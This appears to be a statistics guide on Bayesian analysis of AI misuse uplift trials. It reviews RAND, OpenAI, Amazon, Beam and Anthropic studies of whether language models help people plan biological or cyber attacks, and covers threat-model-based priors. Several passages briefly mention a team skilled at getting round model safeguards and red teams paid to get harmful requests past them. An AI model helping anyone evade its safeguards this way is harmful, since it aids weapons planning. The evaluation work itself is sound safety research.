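These priors are judgements to adjust by simulation. The SD of grades from 0 to 10 cannot exceed 5, which requires half the grades to be 0 and half to be 10. A half-normal prior on the SD with a scale of 10 would therefore put most of its probability on impossible values, even though it might look cautious.

The team term usually matters most. With ten teams per arm, four graders per plan, an SD of 2 between teams and a remaining SD of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2 × (2² + 1.5²/4)/10), or about 0.96 points. An analyst who treated the 80 grades as independent would get 0.56 and be far too confident. Using a hundred graders per plan would only reduce the correct standard error to 0.90, because there would still be only 20 teams.

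Differences in graders' leniency cancel out between the arms if every grader marks the same mix of AI and control plans. If one expert marked all the AI plans and another marked all the control plans, a difference in leniency would be indistinguishable from uplift, and adding plans would not remove this bias.

The model also allows impossible scores near the ends of the scale. If the control group averages 0.3, the normal prior still gives some probability to AI lowering that average by a point. An *ordinal* model avoids the problem by treating AI's effect as multiplying the odds of reaching each grade or better. The earlier prior on the log odds ratio, with mean 0 and SD 1, then works unchanged. If 30% of control plans score at least 5, for example, an odds ratio of 2.7 raises that share to 54%.

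### RAND's 2024 exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that used models from the summer of 2023. Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. The main comparison used 12 teams across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B.

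Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 to 9. The main score was the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility, so a plan that was weak on either scored low. The experts graded the plans separately, met to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest grades, and then graded again. Discussion can correct misreadings, but it also makes the final grades more alike, so the grades from before the meeting are a better measure of how much the graders disagreed.

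Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average (P = 0.64). The 12 published scores give a standard error of 0.46 and a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 0.8. When scaled down to an eight-point range, the prior on the effect has an SD of 1.2. The posterior mean is −0.19, with a credible interval from −1.0 to 0.6. The probability that the models helped is about a third, and the probability that they added at least 0.8 points, a tenth of the range, is 1% to 2%. The exercise is therefore fairly good evidence that those two models did not raise average scores by much.

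But LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The result applies to models with their safeguards on, and is little evidence of what the same models could do without them.

Three extra teams in one scenario show how much depends on who is in a team. All three had a model. Two teams without much experience of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. A team skilled at getting round safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, though its members got their best biological material from reading academic papers. Mouton and colleagues conclude that team composition appears to matter more than access to a model. Adding that one high-scoring team to the AI group would move the average difference from −0.22 to almost exactly zero. (Its score is also not quite comparable, since only four experts graded it and they skipped the discussion, which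 had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.)

The 12 main teams had a between-team SD of about 0.9 within each arm. With so few teams, the true value could easily be from 0.6 to 1.6, so the prior on the SD noticeably affects the width of the interval. The prior matters even more in a study with two or three teams per arm.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes the conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". He thinks this may overstate a result about written plans. He also points out that two plans can get the same low score for different reasons, which the scores don't show.

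### OpenAI's 2024 study and the correction for multiple tests

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of individuals, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, which experts graded without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so expertise may not be the only reason they gained more.

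OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant after a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests to limit the chance of any false alarm. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so correcting for all of them would require a P value below 0.001 on each. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested.

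Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was the wrong one to use. He wrote that it suits a search through many unrelated outcomes, but that this study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He is right about that question. OpenAI itself noted that such methods guard against false positives, while in risk evaluation a false negative may do far more harm.

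Some of his other arguments are weaker. On each of the five tasks, more biologists scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, they would tend to raise its results on every task.

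He also highlighted one task on which four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10, compared with one of 25 without it. This fourfold difference is based on only five successes. With a normal prior of scale 1 on the log odds ratio, the estimated odds ratio is about 1.9, with a credible interval from 0.43 to 8.4. Partial pooling across the tasks would probably shrink the estimate further, since he picked out a striking result.

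An estimate of the average effect needs no correction for multiple tests. If the footnote refers to the biologists' gain of 0.88, the standard error can be at most about 0.52, because a one-sided test at the 5% level would otherwise not be significant. Taking 0.52 and the effect prior from the table above:

- the posterior mean is 0.79 points, with a credible interval from −0.2 to 1.7
- the probability that GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores is about 95%
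- the probability that it raised them by a full point or more is about 33%

"Not statistically significant" conveys none of this, and neither would "significant", which the study could have reported if it had run only one test. OpenAI's summary, that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", is reasonable if a gain of one point on this scale counts as mild. The study could not establish whether it does, and OpenAI called for research on how large a gain would be dangerous.

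The scoring rule complicates the choice of model. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same category. Walsh observes that someone with one early mistake could score about the same as someone who got nothing right. Rules like this push scores towards the bottom of the scale, where a normal model fits worst.

### Amazon's three groups

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a much larger study, which Amazon ran on a model before its release. About 530 non-experts wrote plans in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. (The text gives 527, while the group sizes in the results add up to 531.) The study had three groups:

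- The *control-only* group wrote a plan with an ordinary search engine.
- The *treatment-only* group wrote one with the model.
- The *crossover* group wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another.

This design gives two estimates of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the gain from having the model when writing a plan from scratch, estimated by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with all first plans written without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, estimated by comparing the crossover group's second versions with their first.

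Comparing people with themselves removes most of the differences in ability that made RAND's result so uncertain. But the crossover group also had an extra four-hour session, and no group revised its plans without the model, so the data cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of more time. An analyst therefore needs a prior for how much a second session alone would improve plans. Suppose plans improved by 1.2 points, and the analyst expects the second session to add 0.5 points, with an SD of 0.5. The model's estimated effect is then about 0.7 points, and its 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.7 even with unlimited participants. A fourth group that revised with only the search engine would largely remove the need for this prior.

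Two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing how its writer had worked. An extra expert joined if two grades were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale. This kind of rule can be used to set the prior on disagreement between graders. If equally lenient graders' scores for the same plan have an SD of 1.5, two of them will differ by at least 3 points on about 16% of plans, and if the SD is 2, on about 29%. A pilot that recorded how often the extra grader was needed would show which SD is closer.

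Amazon counted uplift as material if some measure rose by at least a tenth of its range and the rise was significant after a Bonferroni correction, in both the generative and the revisionist comparison. Requiring both comparisons makes it less likely that extra time alone will count as uplift. Only the radiological domain met these criteria, and it no longer did when the tests were repeated after changes to the model's training and content filters.

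The rule is demanding, though, so failing it is weak evidence that uplift is small. The biological comparison for generative uplift had 49 plans written with the model and 90 without. If plan scores have an SD of 2 on a 0 to 10 scale, the standard error is about 0.36. With a correction for 25 tests (an illustrative number), a gain would need to reach about 1.1 points to be significant. A model that truly added one point, the smallest gain that counts as material under the rule, would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The posterior probability that the gain exceeds one point would be more useful to a decision-maker than a pass or a fail.

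### The Beam trial

The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* was far smaller. Ten novices with no scientific education used Reflection's Beam model and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. An expert graded the plans against 14 weighted criteria, and part of the score depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence.

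Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, so the only other Kimi user above zero must have scored roughly 10. Without the top scorer, the gap between the averages would fall from 6.2 points to about 0.7.

Reflection acknowledges that the estimates are uncertain with only 20 participants and that the study "is not statistically significant". It treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. But it says that, given the small sample and the outlier, it can only conclude that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

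That conclusion does not follow from the lack of significance. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups runs from about −6 to 19 points, so the trial could easily have missed a sizeable difference. A small sample and an outlier make the result less certain, so they cannot support a claim that there is no effect.

The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't infer how much AI helped from whether the difference between the two groups was significant. If both models had helped novices equally, the two groups would have scored about the same, however large the help was.

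The low scores do support a more limited argument. If few people succeed with a model, the model can't have added many successes, whatever people would have achieved without it. This could justify a claim that uplift is small, but it depends on how low the true success rate with AI is, and ten people per group can't establish that precisely.

A Bayesian analyst would start by replacing the normal model, because a normal distribution with the Kimi group's average and spread puts about 35% of its probability on scores below zero. A two-part model fits better. It estimates the chance of scoring above zero separately from the size of the scores above zero. With a uniform prior on that chance, the 95% credible interval is 2% to 41% for Beam and 6% to 52% for Kimi K3. The probability that Kimi users were more likely than Beam users to score above zero is 71%. That is slight evidence in Beam's favour,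 consistent with the report's description of a "slight observed relative safety advantage". Only three plans scored above zero, so the prior would largely determine the estimate of the size of non-zero scores.

Statisticians often handle outliers with a heavy-tailed distribution, which reduces the influence of extreme values on the average. This is risky in a misuse study, because a model that helps one person in ten a great deal and the rest not at all may worry a safety team more than one that helps everyone slightly. The person who scored 56 could have been unusually able or found a way of using Kimi K3 that others would find with more time. It is better to keep such a person in the analysis and also estimate how many people pass a threshold set before the trial.

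### No successes among ten people in each arm

Suppose a trial has ten people with AI and ten without, and nobody reaches the threshold. The Beam trial would have had the same result at any threshold above 56, although both of its groups had AI.

If the prior on an arm's success rate is Beta(*a*, *b*), the posterior after ten failures is Beta(*a*, *b* + 10). A uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the posterior is Beta(1, 11), and its 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. Another common default is the *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives the same answer whichever scale the analyst uses for the rate. It puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does, and the resulting upper bound is about 17%.

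The next table adds an ordinary log odds prior. It centres the average of the two arms on 12%, with an SD of 1, and gives the effect a mean of 0 and an SD of 1.

| Prior | 95% upper bound on the success rate in either arm | 95% range for the ratio before the trial | 95% range for the ratio after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate uniform priors | 24% | 1/20 to 20 | 1/36 to 36 |
| Separate Jeffreys priors | 17% | 1/260 to 260 | 1/620 to 620 |
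| Log odds prior | 15% | 1/7.1 to 7.1 | 1/5.8 to 5.8 |

(The ratios are risk ratios in the first two rows and odds ratios in the third.)

The bounds on the success rate differ, but all three priors imply that success is probably uncommon. The ranges for the ratio differ much more, and they all centre on 1 only because each prior treats the two arms alike. Under the separate priors, the trial widens the range, because twenty failures push both rates towards zero and the ratio of two very small numbers can be almost anything.

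For instance, if 1% of novices succeed with or without AI, the chance that all 20 people fail is about 82%. If 0.1% succeed without AI and 5% succeed with it, a fiftyfold uplift, the chance is still 59%. Seeing all 20 fail is therefore only 1.4 times as likely with no uplift as with a fiftyfold uplift.

An analyst should therefore report the success rates, or the difference between them, instead of the ratio. With uniform priors, there is a 95% probability that AI added no more than about 18 percentage points. The Beam trial had no control group, but the 24% bound on each group's success rate also limits how much its model could have added. Neither figure is small enough to dismiss the risk without a threat model that specifies how much uplift matters. Even if one novice in ten would succeed, a group of ten would still all fail about 35% of the time. To bring the upper bound below 1% under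 a uniform prior, a trial would need about 300 people with AI, all of whom failed.

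## Deriving a prior from what a threat model predicts

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, by what steps, and how AI help changes their chance of success. It shows how much uplift matters, and it can also supply the prior for a test. If it implies that AI would double novices' success at a laboratory task, an analyst can use the Bayes factor explained earlier to compare that prediction with the claim of no uplift. The prior's scale then comes from the threat model rather than from forecasters' expectations, which supplied the scale of 1 in the earlier test.

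### From a threat model to a predicted effect

The analyst starts by defining the actor, because the same model may help a student far more than a virologist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and counts something as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. A definition this specific lets a reviewer check whether the trial's participants resemble the actor. The Active Site novices match it on experience, but they worked in an equipped laboratory that someone else had paid for.

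Next, the analyst lists the steps the actor has to complete, marks the one the trial measures, and states how AI would change success at that step and why. A specialist might say, "Novices fail because they can't spot mistakes in their written protocols. A model that can spot them would double the share who finish the core workflow." The analyst needs the reason to predict where the effect should appear. If bad protocols are the obstacle, AI should help more with cloning than with micropipetting, which depends mostly on manual skill.

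The specialist's claim is about success rates, but the analysis uses log odds ratios. If a share *p* succeeds without AI, and AI multiplies that share by *r*, then:

odds ratio = *r*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)

In the core workflow, 6.6% of the control arm succeeded, so doubling the success rate would raise it to 13.2%. The odds ratio is 2 × 0.934 / 0.868 ≈ 2.15, and its natural logarithm is 0.77. The same doubling produces very different odds ratios at other baselines.

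| Success rate without AI | Doubled rate | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.02 | 0.70 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2.15 | 0.77 |
| 12% | 24% | 2.32 | 0.84 |
| 30% | 60% | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 45% | 90% | 11 | 2.40 |
| 55.3% | impossible | – | – |

An analyst who entered every doubling of the success rate as a log odds ratio of ln 2, or 0.69, would be nearly right when success is rare but far too low when the baseline is 45%. When success is common, it is easier to ask the specialist what share of failures AI would prevent. If AI prevented half of the failures in cell culture, the success rate would rise from 55.3% to 77.6%, a log odds ratio of 1.03.

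### Uniform, half-normal or normal

The last choice is the shape of the prior. *Choosing priors*, a chapter of an online course in Bayesian statistics, explains the options with examples from Dienes.

A *uniform* prior suits a theory that sets a lowest and a highest possible effect and gives no reason to favour any value between them. In one example, people in a neutral mood got 70% of answers right on a learning task where guessing gives 50%, so a bad mood that impairs learning could lower accuracy by between 0 and 20 percentage points. The observed drop was 5 points with a standard error of 10, and the Bayes factor was 0.89, which is almost no evidence either way.

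A *half-normal* prior suits a theory that predicts a direction and a rough size, with smaller effects more likely than larger ones. Most threat models fit this description. Specialists can say that AI should help and by roughly how much, but would not be surprised by an effect half that size.

A *normal* prior centred away from zero suits a theory that predicts an effect of a particular size, where a much smaller effect would count against the theory. In a reaction-time study, participants in China outperformed participants in the UK by 50 milliseconds on one kind of learning, with a standard error of 14. If motivation alone explained this gap, the gap on a second kind of learning should be about the same, so the prior for the second gap has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14. The second gap was only 15 milliseconds (standard error 13), and the Bayes factor was 0.25, which means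 the data favoured no gap over this theory by four to one. When a theory gives no margin of error, Dienes has suggested a standard deviation of half the predicted size.

The table applies all three shapes to the Active Site results. Each prior represents a theory that AI multiplies the odds of success by about 2.15, a log odds ratio of 0.77.

| Prior under the uplift theory | Bayes factor for uplift, core workflow | Bayes factor for uplift, cell culture |
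|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.77 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1.54 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| Normal, mean 0.77, standard deviation 0.385 | 0.41 | 2.7 |

The shape makes little difference here, but the predicted size matters more. Doubling the scale of the half-normal to 1.54 lowers the core-workflow factor from 0.55 to 0.32 and the cell-culture factor from 2.6 to 1.7. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on justifying the size.

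### Dienes's rules for finding a size

Some threat models predict the direction of an effect but not its size. Dienes (2019), in *How do I know what my theory predicts?*, offers several rules of thumb for such cases. The most useful one for trials is the *room-to-move* heuristic, which takes the gap between the control group's performance and the ceiling as the largest possible effect. The analyst sets the scale of a half-normal prior to half that gap, so about 95% of the prior lies below the maximum.

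*Choosing priors* gives the example of a theory that predicted higher ratings of partners' nurturance in polyamorous relationships than in monogamous ones. People in monogamous relationships rated their partners at 5.85 on a scale from 1 to 7, so polyamorous ratings could be at most 1.15 points higher. The prior's scale is half of that, about 0.58. The actual difference was −0.05 with a standard error of 0.11, and the Bayes factor was 0.13, which is fairly strong evidence against the theory.

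The heuristic works well for ratings and graded plans, where the top score is finite. But 100% success is infinite on the log odds scale, so the analyst has to pick a realistic ceiling, and that choice can affect the result. For cell culture, a ceiling of 90% success gives a maximum log odds ratio of 1.99, a scale of 1.0 and a Bayes factor of 2.3 for uplift. A ceiling of 99% gives a scale of 2.2 and a Bayes factor of only 1.2. One defensible ceiling is the success rate of trained technicians given the same task and the same eight weeks.

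Dienes's other heuristics apply to more complicated questions:

- The *basic-effect* heuristic is for comparing effects. If AI adds 0.9 points to experts' plans and a theory says it helps novices less, the difference between the two gains should be at most 0.9, because at that point novices gain nothing.
- The *total-effect* heuristic is for explaining an effect. If AI adds 14 percentage points to the success rate, and a theory says it does so partly by improving people's planning, the part due to planning should be at most 14 points.
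- The *ratio-of-scales* heuristic is for slopes. If people use AI for anywhere from 0 to 50 hours and graders mark their plans from 0 to 10, the steepest slope to expect is 0.2 points per hour.
- The *ratio-of-means* heuristic is also for slopes, and uses averages instead of ranges. If people average 40 hours and 4 points, a grade proportional to hours would rise by 0.1 points per hour.

### Why the trial's own result cannot set the prediction

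Dienes does not allow an analyst to base a theory's prediction on the result meant to test it, because that would use the data twice.

Suppose an analyst uses the cell-culture estimate of 0.58 and its standard error of 0.34 as the mean and standard deviation of the uplift theory's prior. The Bayes factor is then 3.1, just past Jeffreys's threshold for substantial evidence, compared with 2.6 for the half-normal based on a predicted doubling. The increase is modest, but a prior built this way is always centered on the trial's own estimate, so the Bayes factor can't fall below 0.71 and the result can't count much against the theory.

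The prediction can draw on other features of the same experiment. The motivation theory's prediction for one kind of learning came from the same participants' results on another, and the room-to-move heuristic relies on the control group's average. Using the control arm's success rate in an uplift trial requires care, because that rate is also half of the comparison. If the control arm does badly by chance, the estimated uplift rises and the prediction changes with it. The safest source for the baseline is therefore one that existed before the trial. The choice makes little difference in the core workflow, where using the forecasters' 12% changes the predicted log odds ratio from 0.77 to 0.84 and the Bayes factor from 0.55 to 0.52.

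### The smallest effect that matters

A specialist's threat model may predict that AI will double novices' success, while a safety policy treats even a 20% increase as important. That 20% is the *material uplift*, the smallest uplift that matters for a decision, and not an estimate of how large the effect will be.

Scaling the prior to a smaller effect than the threat model predicts weakens the test. At the core workflow's baseline, a 20% increase in the success rate is a log odds ratio of 0.20. A half-normal prior with that scale gives a Bayes factor of 0.89 for uplift, because it predicts almost the same data as no uplift. An analyst might then report that the trial was uninformative about the specialist's claim, even though the specialist claimed a larger effect.

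To test whether uplift is material, the analyst needs an *interval hypothesis*, which covers a range of effects instead of a single value. Suppose a policy sets the threshold at an odds ratio of 2.15, which for the core workflow is a doubling of the success rate. One hypothesis is that the log odds ratio is above 0.77 and the other is that it is below. The calculation starts from an estimation prior covering both ranges, here the normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

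Bayes factor for material uplift = posterior odds of an effect above 0.77 / prior odds of an effect above 0.77

| | Core workflow | Cell culture |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of material uplift before the trial | 22% | 22% |
| Probability of material uplift after the trial | 5% | 22% |
| Bayes factor for material uplift | 0.18 | 0.99 |

The data for the core workflow favour an effect below the threshold by about 5.5 to one. The cell culture data favour some uplift over none, but they don't change the odds that the effect is above the threshold.

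The interval test is also less vulnerable to vague priors. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 5 raises the core-workflow evidence against material uplift from 5.5 to about 11, but widening it further cannot raise the evidence above about 13. A test against a point null has no such limit, but here a wider prior spreads out both hypotheses.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has published one of the few numerical thresholds for a human uplift trial. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report released with the model in November 2025) describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Before the trial, Anthropic registered two results that it would treat as an important signal of growing capability: the group with AI averaging more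 than twice the control group's score, or averaging fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with AI | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 |
| Ratio to the control group's average | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 |
| Control group's average (by division) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Gain over the control group (by subtraction) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
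| Average critical failures | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 therefore came just short of the twofold threshold. But the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. Both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic notes that the control group scored higher in the longer trial. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8%, while the gain in points rose by nearly half. If the control group had averaged above 0.5, no model could have doubled its score. A threshold stated as a gain in points, or as a share of the gap between the control group's score and the maximum, would not have this problem.

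The result is also imprecise. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic published these ratios without confidence intervals and that the differences between models may be noise. The Opus 4.5 trial had ten people with AI and 11 without. Assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. A flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio would then give a probability of about 46% that the true ratio was above 2. A result of 2.03 would have crossed the threshold, although it hardly differs from 1.97.

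In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but it would now call the result notable only if the group with AI averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, rather than 4.5. The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used Opus 4.6, and scored significantly better than the six with only the internet. Their result was not notable by the new threshold but would have been by the old one. Anthropic had said that it might revise the threshold, and it explains that the new one reflects how much is already published about the task. A reviewer comparing the two system cards should still apply the same threshold to both.

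None of these figures converts directly into a prior on success. According to Anthropic, a single critical failure would probably ruin the procedure, so the relevant measure is the share of people who produce a protocol with none. Nobody using Mythos Preview did. Suppose, for illustration, that the 18 possible failures are equally likely and independent. An average of 4.5 failures then implies that 0.6% of protocols have none, and an average of 1.8 implies 15%. Reducing the average from 6.6 to 4.3 would multiply the share of flawless protocols by about 27, from 0.03% to 0.7%. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows why a doubled score doesn't imply a doubled chance of success. Anthropic adds that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

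For its later models, Anthropic bases its overall decisions on judgement across many kinds of evidence. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's upper threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. After the next version, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to run larger trials with human participants and to work with outside groups on new evaluations for that threshold.

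### A safety case based on time

Some threat models are already quantitative. Clymer and colleagues sketch a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low, in which AI causes harm by saving people time. It has four ingredients:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f*(*t*), the distribution of how much time actors are willing to spend
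- *p*(*t*), the probability that an actor who spends time *t* succeeds

Expected annual harm is then:

harm = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this once with no AI assistant and once with the assistant and its safeguards, and the difference is the uplift in risk. To measure how much the safeguards help, the developer pays a red team to get harmful requests past them and records how long it takes. The extra time shifts the curve *p*(*t*) to the right, so actors need longer to reach the same chance of success, and more of them give up before succeeding.

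A trial's duration determines which part of this curve applies. The next table uses invented numbers for an assistant without safeguards and assumes, for simplicity, that the trial's task covers the whole pathway.

| Time an actor will spend | Share of actors | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.5% | 2% | 4 |
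| 12 months | 10% | 3% | 6% | 2 |
| All actors | 100% | 0.55% | 1.6% | 2.9 |

This threat model predicts that AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.9 across all actors. But an eight-week trial falls between the top two rows, where the predicted ratio is about 4. An analyst who used 2.9 for the trial would be testing a prediction that the model doesn't make.

Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, among other things, that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that the number of attempts per year is fixed. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that they overstate the risk. This is sensible in a safety case but backfires in a Bayes factor, because an exaggerated prediction is easier to refute. If a developer cautiously assumes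 that AI would multiply success at the core workflow by five instead of two, the scale rises from 0.77 to 1.94, and the evidence for no uplift rises from 1.8 to 3.8. A prior for a test should therefore reflect what the specialist actually expects, and any safety margin should be applied when making the decision.

### Cyber risk models built from expert estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The paper first estimates these quantities for a world without useful AI, using incident data and expert review, then examines how they would change if attackers had AI systems that could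 solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

For one ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals, discussed their disagreements, and estimated again. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues also used language models prompted to act as experts. They then drew values at random from each expert's distributions, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. Pooling the results gives a distribution for the total risk that reflects the disagreement between experts. Current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios.

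An analyst can use such draws directly as a prior, without choosing a distribution shape, but should include only the part of the predicted effect that the trial measures. If AI doubles the total risk by multiplying both the number of attempts and the probability of success by 1.41, a trial of success rates should find a ratio of 1.41. At a baseline of 6.6%, that is a log odds ratio of 0.38, about half the 0.77 for a doubled success rate. If AI doubled the risk entirely by attracting more attackers, the trial should find no uplift, so that result would not show that AI had left the risk unchanged.

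The experts disagreed much less about probabilities of success, which are the part relevant to a trial, than about quantities, such as the number of attackers. For quantities, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift than the human experts, and they were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. A prior based on the simulated experts alone could therefore be too low and too narrow. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but say that publishing the numbers helps experts find where they disagree.

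### When the trial measures one link in a chain

Most threat models describe a chain of steps, and a trial usually measures one. Anterola and colleagues write the probability of completing the chain as a product, where each *p* is the chance of completing a step given success at all the earlier ones:

probability of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

They argue that large uplift at steps that depend on information may barely raise the total probability of success while steps that depend on materials and manual skill remain very difficult. This is true of the absolute increase, but the ratio can still be large. If AI doubles *p*₁ and leaves the other probabilities unchanged, it doubles their product, however small the others are. The ratio is limited because the probability at each step cannot exceed 1. A policy therefore has to specify whether it uses the ratio or the absolute increase.

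Success rates at the other steps may also change. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete the first step from 20% to 40%. If those who would have succeeded without AI complete the next step 30% of the time, but those who needed AI do so only 15% of the time, success at both steps rises only 1.5-fold, from 6% to 9%, even though success at the measured step doubled.

Some steps also have alternative routes. If an actor can try two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Doubling the chance on one route raises this to 28%, a ratio of about 1.5. Anterola and colleagues point out that treating such a step as a single route also understates the overall chance.

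An analyst has to convert a threat model's prediction for the whole chain into a prediction for the step the trial measures, and an error in that conversion can ruin a careful test. Suppose a threat model predicts that AI doubles the chance of completing a four-step chain. If all the help comes at the step the trial measures, the predicted log odds ratio at a 6.6% baseline is 0.77. If the help is spread evenly across the steps, AI multiplies the chance of success at each step by only 1.19, and the predicted log odds ratio is 0.19.

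Suppose the help is spread evenly across the steps, but the analyst assumes that it all comes at the measured step and uses a normal prior with mean 0.77 and standard deviation 0.1. A trial with nearly 50 times as many people as Active Site gives an estimate of exactly 0.19, with a standard error of 0.1. The Bayes factor is then about 1,000 to one in favour of no uplift, even though the threat model was right that AI doubles the chance of completing the chain, because the narrow prior put all of the help at the measured step.

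The analyst can avoid this by including the uncertainty about the link in the prior. If the measured step could account for any share of the doubling, from none to all, and every share is equally likely, the predicted log odds ratio is close to uniform between 0 and 0.77. With that prior, the large trial gives a factor of 1.9 in favour of uplift. For the actual core-workflow result, the factor in favour of no uplift falls from 1.8 to 1.4, which is reasonable given that the analyst doesn't know which steps in the chain the AI helps with.

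Links borrowed from another threat model need the same treatment. In an illustrative chain for attacks that take over a company's network, Anterola and colleagues used step probabilities from a model of ransomware attacks, which have different hardest steps. When they varied two of the borrowed values over plausible ranges, the chance of completing the chain ranged from about 5% to 12%. In cybersecurity, researchers can eventually correct such values using incident data and test networks. Biological attacks have almost no past cases, so their links remain expert judgements that nobody can check against outcomes.

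This affects thresholds as well as priors. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers act when a simulation of the whole chain shows success rising by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. They would also require the uplift to come from the hardest steps, so that gains in easily found information could not trigger the threshold on their own. They call this a specification, not a usable rule, because no one has yet published the step-by-step estimates it needs. Until someone does, a trial of one step cannot show whether AI has doubled the risk, whether or not the trial finds a twofold uplift.

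## When a vague prior will do without a precise threat model

Most analysts have to report a trial before anyone has worked out a threat model in that much detail. Whether a vague prior will do instead depends on its purpose and the data. A vague prior is usually acceptable for estimating an effect if there are many successes, the scale is sensible and the analyst reports a range. It is risky if there are few successes, if the analysis pools several tasks, or if the estimate is a ratio and almost nobody succeeds without AI. It is unsuitable as the prior for the alternative to "no uplift" in a Bayes factor, because of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

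### Where a vague prior does little harm

One way to judge whether successes are plentiful is to calculate the weight that the weak prior (a standard deviation of 1 on the log odds ratio) would get. If that is less than about 10%, replacing the prior with a vaguer one can't move the estimate far. When success is rare, getting below 10% takes about 18 successes in each arm. In the Active Site trial, the weak prior gets 10% of the weight for cell culture and 32% for the core workflow. Having few failures also raises the prior's weight, so it still gets 14% for micropipetting, which had 122 successes but only 31 failures.

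A cancer trial shows how little the prior can matter when the data are clear. *A Bayesian re-assessment of two Phase II trials of gemcitabine* uses a sceptical prior, with only a 5% chance that more than a fifth of previously treated patients would respond to the drug. Thirteen of 27 responded, which raised that probability to 99%.

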